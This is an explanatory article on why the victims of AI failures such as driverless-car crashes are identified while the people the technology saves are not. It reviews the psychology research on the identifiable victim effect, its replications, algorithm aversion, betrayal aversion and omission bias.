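# Identified Victims, Statistical Benefits and Public Tolerance of AI Failures

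## Why are the people an AI harms known and the people it saves unknown?

An AI system that takes over a dangerous task such as driving can do much less harm than the people who did it before and still injure or kill somebody. That victim can be named, and the victim or their family may well sue. Nobody can identify the people who would have died if humans were still driving, and those people do not know they were saved. Economists and psychologists have studied this difference between identified and statistical lives since the 1960s, mostly in medicine and public safety. It creates a practical problem for AI because regulators, juries and customers see the failures, while most of the benefit consists of accidents that never happened.

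A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 illustrates why the people an AI harms are known and the people it saves are not. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near an elementary school and hurried into the road between that car and a large SUV stopped ahead of it. An empty driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A school security camera and the taxi's own cameras recorded the crash.

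Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a defect investigation. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists one crash and one injury, and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that some critics wanted the service suspended, while other local advocates defended the company.

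According to Axios' summary in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo's position was that the car had performed exactly as planned. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company wrote that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that is right, she is one of the people the technology helped. But her injury was recorded on video, while the evidence that the car helped her comes from a simulation supplied by Waymo. The comparison also starts when the child steps out, so it can't settle NHTSA's question of whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, when a careful parent might have been driving at 10 mph.

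The people an AI saves usually can't be identified. Waymo estimates that its fleet, which drives over 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days, but nobody can say where those crashes would have happened or who would have been hurt.

### Identified and statistical lives

The distinction comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), the psychology paper that did most to analyze the idea, opens with the essay's best-known passage. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers who flood the post office with coins for her. He then imagined a report that without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will get worse and preventable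 deaths will rise very slightly. In that case, he wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks."

An identified victim is a particular person whom others know has been harmed or is in danger. The person's name need not be public. The NTSB did not publish the name of the girl in Santa Monica, but she is still an identified victim. A statistical victim, or statistical life, is a person who statistically will be harmed or escape harm, but whom nobody can identify. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to do more for an identified victim than for statistical victims in the same need, though experimenters still disagree about its size. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) links the effect to the habit of prioritizing treatment over prevention.

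Schelling did not think this behavior irrational. Econlib quotes the economist Robert Frank's retelling of Schelling's comparison, in which a community will spend millions to rescue one person from a mine but refuse to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save a life a year on average. Schelling thought the community values the two purchases differently because leaving a known person to die is different from running a small risk on the road.

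Timing is a large part of the reason. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that people usually weigh a statistical risk before anything has happened and an identified case afterwards, when the question of blame is hard to avoid. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes statistical victims as people not yet determined. They can become identified later, as when a driver goes off the road where a guardrail should have been. The people a safer machine harms are also identified when it crashes, but the people it spares never are, because no event shows who they are.

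### A worked example

In an imaginary country, human drivers kill 40,000 people a year. The figure is illustrative but not far from the American one; *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 36,096 US road deaths for 2019. If machines replaced all the drivers and killed one fifth as many people, 8,000 a year, then 32,000 fewer people would die each year.

Suppose AI drivers cut a year's road deaths from 40,000 to 8,000, and 2,000 of those 8,000 people would have died on the road that year anyway. Then 38,000 of the original 40,000 survive, 6,000 people die who would have lived, and the net gain is 38,000 − 6,000 = 32,000 lives.

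Let H be the number of deaths with human drivers, M the number with machines, and x the number of people who would die either way. The machines save H − x people and kill M − x people who would otherwise have lived. The difference is H − M whatever x is, so annual totals are not enough to determine x. For example, if deaths fall from 40,000 to 8,000, the net gain is 32,000 lives. If x is 8,000, the machines kill nobody who would otherwise have lived. If x is zero, they save all 40,000 people and kill 8,000 others.

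The 8,000 people killed, about 22 a day, are all identified, while none of the 38,000 survivors knows they were saved. Because nobody can reliably tell which of the deaths belong to the 2,000 and which to the 6,000, each bereaved family can reasonably believe that a human driver would have avoided the crash that killed their relative.

A safer technology changes who is harmed as well as how many. The philosopher Patrick Lin made this point in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013), when driverless cars were still prototypes. He wrote that halving 32,000 annual road deaths might mean saving 20,000 people and causing 4,000 new deaths. He thought people would hesitate over a car that saved all 32,000 but killed 31,000 others, despite the net gain of 1,000 lives. The victims change because the causes of crashes change, from drunk or angry driving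 to software bugs and misaligned sensors. In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, went under a truck trailer and its driver died. Lin's *Tesla Autopilot Crash* argued that in an ordinary car the man would have seen the truck and braked or swerved. That is a guess about one crash, and the general claim that the victims change does not depend on it.

In the example, visible victims multiply during the stage before full replacement. The table assumes that deaths rise in proportion to miles and that the machines stay five times as safe throughout.

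| Share of driving done by machines | Deaths with a human driving | Deaths with a machine driving | All road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39,600 | 80 | 39,680 |
| 10% | 36,000 | 800 | 36,800 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Total deaths fall at every step while machine deaths rise. Machine deaths could rise even if the machines improved. If they became twice as safe between the 1% row and the 50% row, they would still kill 2,000 people a year, up from 80. Waymo cautions readers of its safety data that more miles bring more collisions, so the count can rise while the rate per mile falls. News coverage tends to follow the count rather than the rate.

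### Human baseline, parity and safety multiple

The human baseline is the rate of harm when people do the same task under comparable conditions. A system is at parity when its rate of harm equals that baseline. The safety multiple is the baseline divided by the system's rate of harm, so it is 1 at parity and below 1 for a system more dangerous than people. The machines in the example have a multiple of 5.

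Companies switch between "percent fewer" and "times fewer". Waymo told the US Senate that its cars had "10x fewer" crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, which is the same as 90% fewer. The multiple is 1 divided by the share of harm that remains, so 80% fewer is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 times fewer. The reduction is 1 − 1/multiple.

| Reduction in harm | Safety multiple | Deaths left out of 40,000 |
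|---|---|---|
| 0% (parity) | 1 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 20,000 |
| 80% | 5 | 8,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,000 |

The two scales give very different impressions near the bottom of the table. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the multiple, though it sounds like a small change. That step saves 2,000 more lives a year, compared with 20,000 for the step from parity to a multiple of 2.

"Comparable conditions" is the hard part of the definition. Waymo builds its baseline from police crash records and mileage data in the cities it serves. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury-crash count upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The resulting human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95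 in Phoenix, so a car with the same crash rate in both cities would have a multiple more than three times as high in San Francisco.

The estimated safety benefit also depends on the comparison vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, but 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance. In other words, the general population had 12.5 times as many claims as Waymo, and the recent cars had 10 times as many. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) objects to comparisons with the average driver because the average includes many old cars with no safety technology. It also recommends reporting minor and major collisions separately.

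The comparison also depends on which human is chosen. The average driver includes people who are drunk or reading their phones. Waymo's Santa Monica model used a tougher standard, a fully attentive driver, and a system could easily outperform the average driver but do worse than the attentive one. Official rules leave some of this open. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that the UN and EU regulations on automated driving both take human performance as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the particular conditions a system operates in. Engineers' names for parity rules include "positive risk balance" and the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), both of which appear in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

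### Political durability

A high multiple does not guarantee that a system stays in use. Political durability is a deployment's ability to keep its permits, customers and legal footing after serious failures become public. Until a system has had a public failure, its political durability is untested, however good its record.

Permits are the easiest evidence to check. KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat* (2025) explains that a driverless taxi company in California needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, but needs nothing from the city or county. Restrictions can be partial, so counting only outright bans would miss some of them. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state ordered Waymo off its freeways in November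 2026. The company linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Legislation is slower and noisier evidence. KitKat, the cat in KQED's headline, was a well-loved resident of San Francisco's Mission District. Jenni and Loewenstein had noted that identifiable victims need not be human, giving the example of three gray whales trapped under Arctic ice in 1988. After KitKat's death, city supervisor Jackie Fielder introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on whether to have driverless cars at all, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). The resolution changes no law by itself, but it shows where pressure is building.

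Withdrawals and usage are harder to interpret. A company may leave a city because it is losing money and mention safety only in passing, or the reverse. Riders may keep booking while legislators turn hostile, and an agency may leave a permit in place because it has not finished its inquiry. It is useful to compare the same records over the months before and after a failure.

### The legal terms

McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) presents the Santa Monica crash as a discussion topic for business-law classes. In the United States, the two main claims an injured person can bring are negligence and product liability. A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant owed the person a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. A product liability claim is against the maker or seller of a defective product. In many states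 the plaintiff must prove the defect but not carelessness. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, warnings or design. A design is legally defective if it was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer alternative was feasible.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, missed earnings and pain. A court may also award punitive damages to punish the defendant, generally for conduct much worse than a mistake, such as knowingly ignoring a danger. Both require an injured plaintiff, so the people a technology spares have no case to bring and can appear only as a figure in the defendant's evidence. Under no-fault compensation, a fund or insurer pays injured people without proof that anyone was to blame, and in exchange the law often limits their right to sue.

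## How strong is the identifiable victim effect?

If people care far more about a known victim than about unnamed ones, it may be hard to keep permits for a machine that saves thousands of strangers but injures one child. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people care that much more. Early experiments suggested that identifying a victim could more than double a donation, but later, larger ones have mostly found an effect close to zero. Nearly all the experiments measured willingness to help someone in need, which is quite different from how people react to an accident.

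The identifiable victim effect looks stronger in famous cases than in the data. In late 1987 an eighteen-month-old Texan, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours trapped in a well, and Americans sent her family over $700,000. Writers on the subject still retell her story, but they chose it because the response was extraordinary. Many children with names and photographs raise very little money, and writers don't cite them. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hear about either identified or statistical victims.

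### Four explanations

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four differences between identified and statistical victims to find out which of them matters. People know vivid details about an identified victim, the victim's death is certain unless somebody acts, and the decision comes after the danger has struck rather than before. The identified victim also makes up the whole of the group at risk, which they called the reference group. Before an airliner crashes and kills all 120 passengers, for instance, the reference group is the millions of people who fly. After the crash, it is only the 120 who were on board.

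In the first study, 86 people rated how important it was for the government to deal with various risks. One road program would save 25 of the 50,000 people who died each year in American traffic, and another would save all 25 who died each year at one highway interchange. The interchange program was rated higher by 44 people and lower by 13. A separate group of 41 saw the two programs side by side. Of these, 21 chose the interchange program, 3 chose the national one, and the rest called them equal. So people seemed to endorse the preference even when they compared the programs directly.

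The other explanations had little support. Describing an injured motorist as a young secretary on her way to visit her parents did not make her rescue seem more important than that of an anonymous person. Deaths that were certain to happen got higher ratings than probable ones, but only from people who could not compare the two directly. Raters also put prevention ahead of rescue, which is the opposite of what the timing explanation predicts.

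In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, Jenni and Loewenstein first tested whether the effect existed. Participants imagined running a hospital and refusing to pay for something that had a 0.1% chance of saving a child from lead poisoning, after which a child died. They felt about 0.8 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, if they had refused treatment to a patient already in the hospital than if they had refused a screening program. When Jenni and Loewenstein varied the four features separately, only the reference group made much difference, and that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06). They wondered whether the effect should be called the "percentage of reference group saved effect". They also saw another possible explanation, that a plan to end all deaths at one interchange sounds more believable, or better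 value, than a plan to prevent 25 deaths out of 50,000.

Later evidence on the reference group is fairly encouraging. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies, with 9,187 participants, on what makes people help. When people saw only one project, the share of patients it could rescue was the easiest feature for them to judge. There is some reason for caution, though. *Numbing or sensitization* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues) retested another classic finding of this kind, that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000, and specialists now cite the replication as a qualification to that finding.

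The explanation is awkward to use in policy because the reference group depends on how someone describes the risk. The girl in Santa Monica was one of the few hundred children arriving at a school that morning, and also one of the very many pedestrians Waymo's cars pass in a week. A critic will probably prefer the first description and the company the second.

### Numbers, photographs and statistics

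Small and Loewenstein doubted that the reference group fully explained the effect. In their 2003 experiments, they identified the victim without telling donors anything that could win their sympathy. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, then took the money back from half of them, chosen by a draw. Each student who had kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who their partner was. Students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

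A field version gave a similar result. Small and Loewenstein paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. The letter said that the charity either had already chosen the family who would get the house or had yet to choose one. Donors gave an average of $2.93 when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. Small and Loewenstein suspected that emotion caused the difference, but another group of students reported similar levels of sympathy and responsibility after reading either version.

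Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, tested whether the number of victims affects how much people would give. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug, and varied how much the students learned about the children. The table gives the average amount, in shekels, that students said they would contribute.

| What students learned | One child | Eight children |
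|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.90 | 43.48 |

Identifying the recipients raised contributions for one child but not for eight children. However, each test group had only about 30 students, and gifts varied very widely within each group. Adding the child's age nearly halved the average gift, but the difference was not statistically significant and is hard to explain except as chance.

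A second study, with 112 students, repeated the pattern and found that a single identified child also caused the most distress. In the third, 78 students could give real money, and they gave 6.37 shekels for one child and 3.22 for the group of eight. Every child in the third study was identified, so it compared one victim with several, not identified victims with statistical ones. That makes it weaker evidence than it looks that the effect survives when donors have to pay, although supporters often cite it as proof.

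The experiment closest to a public argument about AI safety is probably the one Small, Loewenstein and Slovic report in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They paid people $5 to complete a survey and gave them a letter from Save the Children. One version described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and included her picture. The other gave figures on hunger in Africa. Among 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17. Some participants first read a short lesson that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. With the lesson, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts for the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26.

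In a follow-up with 159 people, the researchers put Rokia's story and the statistics in the same letter. Donations averaged $1.43, compared with $2.38 for Rokia's story alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. In another study, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings, but the exercise again made no difference to donations for statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically weakens sympathy for an identified person without creating any for statistical victims. If this applied to AI, a company could weaken the response to a victim's story by publishing its safety record beside it, but could not make people care about the lives it had saved. However, the finding has not held up well in later research.

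### What r = .05 means

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 experimental results and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping. The effect was reliable mainly under conditions such as a request for money, a single victim, or a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need.

A correlation of 1 would mean that identification completely determined how much people helped, and 0 that it made no difference. At r = .05, identification accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping (.05 squared is .0025). If half of all the people a charity approaches give something, about 52.5% of those who saw an identified victim would give, compared with 47.5% of those who saw statistics. Amounts in the Save the Children experiments typically varied by about $2 around the average, so r = .05 corresponds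 to a difference of roughly 20 cents, compared with the original gap of $1.66 between Rokia and the statistics.

Effects this small are also hard to detect. A simple two-group experiment needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting r = .05. The classic experiments had between 76 and 247 people. If the true effect was near .05, most studies of that size should have found no significant effect, and those that did find one must have overestimated its size.

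Journals have tended to print positive results more readily than null ones, and this publication bias inflates any average based on published work. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data to correct for it and arrived at r = .002. In the charity example, that would mean 50.1% of people giving versus 49.9%. The three studies in the set with the most statistical power had also found effects of almost zero. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found r = .004.

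The correction is disputed. The method, which Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023) set out in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, averages the estimates of 12 statistical models, some of which assume that there is no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this can pull an estimate toward zero even when a real effect exists, so a result near zero does not by itself prove that there is no effect.

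An average can hide exceptions, and for AI failures these matter more than whether the average effect is .05 or .002, since both are tiny. Lee and Feeley found the effect most reliable for victims like a photographed child who did nothing to deserve her misfortune, and this is also the kind of victim most likely to damage a driverless car company's reputation.

### The failed replications

Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the 2007 experiment with Rokia and found no effect. FORRT, an open-science group, reports in its replication atlas entry on *Sympathy and callousness* that identification explained .000 of the variation, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. That interval rules out anything like the original result but just includes Lee and Feeley's average, which is .0025 on the same scale.

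*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* (Majumder et al., 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 1,835 Americans in place of the original 112 Israeli students. It used the same photographs and nearly the same story. Participants imagined having $5 to give and offered about $3 on average, whether there was one child or eight and whether or not they saw names and faces. The only clear difference came from a condition the researchers had added, in which people offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American.

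Defenders of the effect can reply that the response scale could have hidden a difference. The Israeli students could name any sum, while the Americans could offer no more than $5, and in one condition about 36% of them offered the maximum. The more obvious reply, that imaginary money is a poor test because generosity costs nothing, is weaker because Kogut and Ritov's original study also used hypothetical gifts and found an effect.

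The samples and materials also differed. The Americans were online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the children's names had changed, and the researchers had slightly distorted the photographs to protect their identity. Any of these differences could matter. Majumder and colleagues answer that an effect that appears only with certain pictures, or only among Israeli undergraduates, would have little practical importance. That seems right, particularly if the effect is meant to explain how a whole country reacts to AI.

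*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) addressed the complaint about imaginary money. It was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the results existed. In two experiments with 3,671 participants, people chose between an option that was better for themselves and one that was better for a real child in a charity's program. The first experiment used the minimal identification from Small and Loewenstein's 2003 study, and the second gave the child's name, age, gender, nationality and photograph. In both experiments, participants who knew how their choice would affect the child were no more likely to help an identified child than an unidentified one. Because people chose between two fixed options, the experiments could have missed a small change in how much people would give, but they should have detected a large one.

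In *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup* (2026), René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam checked which findings about giving hold up when other researchers test them again. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that the identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, but that the effects of asking people face to face and matching their donations did.

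Identification probably has a small effect in some settings, perhaps including those with pictures of poor children. The gaps of a dollar or more in the early papers were probably due mostly to luck and selective publication.

### From giving to blaming

Evidence about charitable giving may not carry over to how people react after a driverless car crash, when they decide whether to be angry, whether to ride in one, and whether to support a ban. A weak effect on donations does not prove that the effect on anger is also weak.

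In a well-known experiment on punishment, *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) found that people punished identified wrongdoers more severely than equivalent unidentified ones, even when identification gave them no meaningful information about the person. Participants' self-reported anger accounted for the difference. Small and Loewenstein proposed that any feeling, good or bad, is stronger toward a definite target.

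If that is true of companies as well as people, it could matter a great deal for AI. Thousands of different drivers cause a year's road deaths, and few of them are known outside their own towns. One or two firms would be responsible for all the deaths in a driverless fleet. The public could be angry with the firm without knowing anything about the victim. But nobody should lean hard on this. The 2005 experiment concerned individual people, and later results conflict. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, the plan for a further study, notes that there has been little research on identified offenders and that several experiments found identification worked in their favor. (Whether people blame machines more than humans for the same harm is a separate question.)

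Few studies have tested the effect on risk and public policy, and some of the closest are still Jenni and Loewenstein's. In one, people read a news story about a man or woman trapped in a collapsed parking garage after an earthquake, and said how strongly they would support closing a nearby freeway to make the rescue slightly safer. The closure would have lengthened commutes by an hour and a half. Some readers learned the victim's name, job and family circumstances, and some also saw a photograph. Neither the personal details nor the photograph increased support for the closure.

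Other studies come at the matter from the side:

- Jenni and Loewenstein cite a 1990 experiment by Ritov and Baron in which people were less willing to accept a vaccine's risks when the side effects threatened a smaller group, even though nobody could tell in advance who belonged to it. This is the reference-group effect applied to harm from a protective product, and it needs no identified victim.
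- Kogut and Ritov cite work by Redelmeier and Tversky showing that doctors were more likely to order an extra test when they considered one patient than when they considered a group of similar patients.
- They also cite a 1996 study by Stapel and Velthuijsen, in which vivid newspaper reports of car accidents raised readers' estimates of their own risk. It would be the most relevant of all, but investigators later found that Diederik Stapel had fabricated data in dozens of papers, so it deserves very little weight.
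- Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, took the question to moral dilemmas about who should receive a scarce resource. Erlandsson lists their paper among those that cast doubt on how robust the effect is.

No published experiment appears to have varied whether the victim of an AI failure was identified and then measured support for a fine, a suspension or a ban. A simple experiment could do this by having participants read about the same crash and the same safety record, with the victim named and pictured in one version and only counted in the other. A second pair of versions would have a human driver, to separate the effect of identifying the victim from the effect of the driver being a machine.

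People killed by ordinary drivers are identified victims too. In the earlier example, human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars kill 8,000. If identification were all that mattered, the deaths caused by human drivers should provoke five times the outcry. The identifiable victim effect therefore can't explain why one fatal driverless crash attracts more attention than an ordinary fatal crash. Novelty, anger at a particular company and attitudes to machines are more plausible explanations.

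The identifiable victim effect also has trouble explaining bans. Taking a fleet off the road doesn't help the person it has already hurt. It protects people the fleet might hurt later, who are no more identifiable than the people human drivers would hurt in its place. A stronger concern for identified victims should instead lead to generous help for the injured person. Erlandsson found that even in medical aid, where it is possible to help the identified person, people did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones. They did prefer saving fewer patients now to saving more in the future. That preference may be a bigger obstacle than the identifiable victim effect for a technology whose benefits are mostly still to come.

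The effect can more plausibly help explain which failures become well known. Reporters and campaigners can build a story more easily around a crash involving a child outside a school, especially with video, than around an injury rate. Even a small difference in sympathy could affect which accidents editors choose to cover, though nobody has measured how large this influence is.

Even if the psychological effect were zero, identified victims would still have a practical advantage, because courts and investigators act on injuries that have already happened.

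## Is harm by a machine judged more harshly than harm by a person?

People do not reliably blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake. When a driver and an automated car both fail to prevent a death, people tend to blame the driver more. But they lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it err, and in surveys they rate a death caused by an automated car as somewhat worse than an ordinary road death. These reactions could turn the public against a safer machine even if the identifiable victim effect is close to zero.

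### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs as well as a person or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In one, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each. Others saw the results of their own predictions, the results of both, or no results. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

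Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on the human forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions. People's confidence in themselves averaged 2.47 if they had seen their own mistakes and 2.70 if they had not, a difference small enough to be chance. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

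The model was only slightly more accurate than the participants, though. It missed a student's true position by 23 percentiles on average, against their 27, so people who expected a sophisticated model to do much better had reason to be disappointed. In another task, ranking American states by airline passengers, people made about twice as much error as the model. They were still less willing to use it after seeing it work, but the effect was weaker. The published test results imply a correlation of about .38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in the student task, and about .15 in the larger airline experiment. The payments and participants also differed, so this is only a hint that a large advantage in accuracy weakens the aversion.

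Control also seems to matter. Participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, which suggests that drivers might resist automation more than taxi passengers do. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Drivers using an assistance system can make similar adjustments, unlike passengers in a driverless taxi.

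*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which people who had seen no predictions were also more confident in the model than in themselves. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes. They may therefore trust a driverless car company a good deal until its first bad crash.

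Patients may be warier of a computer's advice from the start. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor than from a computer. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a finding that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. So a doctor who used AI and made fewer mistakes might face more criticism for each one. But these studies are old, and their participants had little experience of the software. Someone who uses AI every day has already seen it make many mistakes, so one more will probably change their opinion less.

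### Betrayal aversion

Betrayal aversion is the tendency to dislike a harm more when something meant to protect people causes it. The standard demonstration is a 2003 experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Moral heuristics* (2005). Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, Car A's driver had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Car B's driver had a 1% chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag.

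| Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by the impact | 200 | 100 |
| Killed by the airbag | 0 | 1 |
| Total killed | 200 | 101 |

More than two-thirds of participants chose Car A, accepting 100 more deaths from impact to avoid one death from an airbag. Car A is the better choice only if an airbag death is more than 100 times as bad as an impact death. People who chose between a plain 2% risk and a plain 1.01% risk took the lower one, so the participants had not simply misread the numbers. Koehler and Gershoff found similar results for vaccines and smoke alarms.

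Sunstein thinks people are misapplying a sensible rule, which is to punish betrayals of trust. The rule makes sense for a babysitter who steals, but an airbag cannot be disloyal, and he argues that people should buy one if it lowers their total risk. In a reply titled *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) maintained that avoiding such products may be reasonable. People may feel safer in a world where they can rely on protective things, and be willing to give something up for that, though it is harder to see why they would accept a doubled risk of death.

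Sunstein also expected people to show much the same aversion to betrayal when choosing for somebody else. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) tested this and found that the aversion was weaker. It also weakened when the product failed to act rather than acting harmfully, and when people saw the risks in pictures. This is fairly good news for driverless cars, since regulators choose for other people and can view the risks in charts. A taxi is also a less obvious case of betrayal than an airbag, because its main job is to take people somewhere, though the difference is smaller if a company advertises its cars mainly as a way to save lives.

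Economists use "betrayal" in a slightly different sense. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) offered people in six countries a gamble whose outcome depended either on another player or on chance. With the same odds and payoffs, people were less willing to gamble when the outcome depended on another player. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* cautions that loss aversion, weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, could explain part of such results. If people think of a driverless car as closer to chance than to a person, this kind of betrayal aversion would even count in its favor.

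### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. It would make a regulator more comfortable keeping driverless cars off the road, which allows the usual road deaths to continue, than licensing them, which will cause deaths.

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarizes Ritov and Baron's 1990 test of omission bias in vaccination decisions. Participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should accept up to 9 in 10,000. Most people's limit was well below that. Among the reluctant, it averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk.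 A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 8, and so expose the child to the flu's higher risk of death.

Participants were much less reluctant when the researchers told them that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. Omission bias should likewise matter less on the road when more of the machine's victims are people human drivers would have killed (x in the earlier example). But this overlap looks smaller when a crash has an obviously mechanical cause.

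Omission bias may also influence real choices. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. People with the bias were more likely to resist vaccinating their children. The sample was small and unusual, and parents who already distrusted the vaccine may have answered the hypothetical questions accordingly. A later study, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, linked parents' omission bias to how guilty they expected to feel about side effects.

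In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. They argue that the questions in earlier studies had created a false impression of reluctance to vaccinate. Their participants chose whichever option they expected to regret less, which for some was vaccination.

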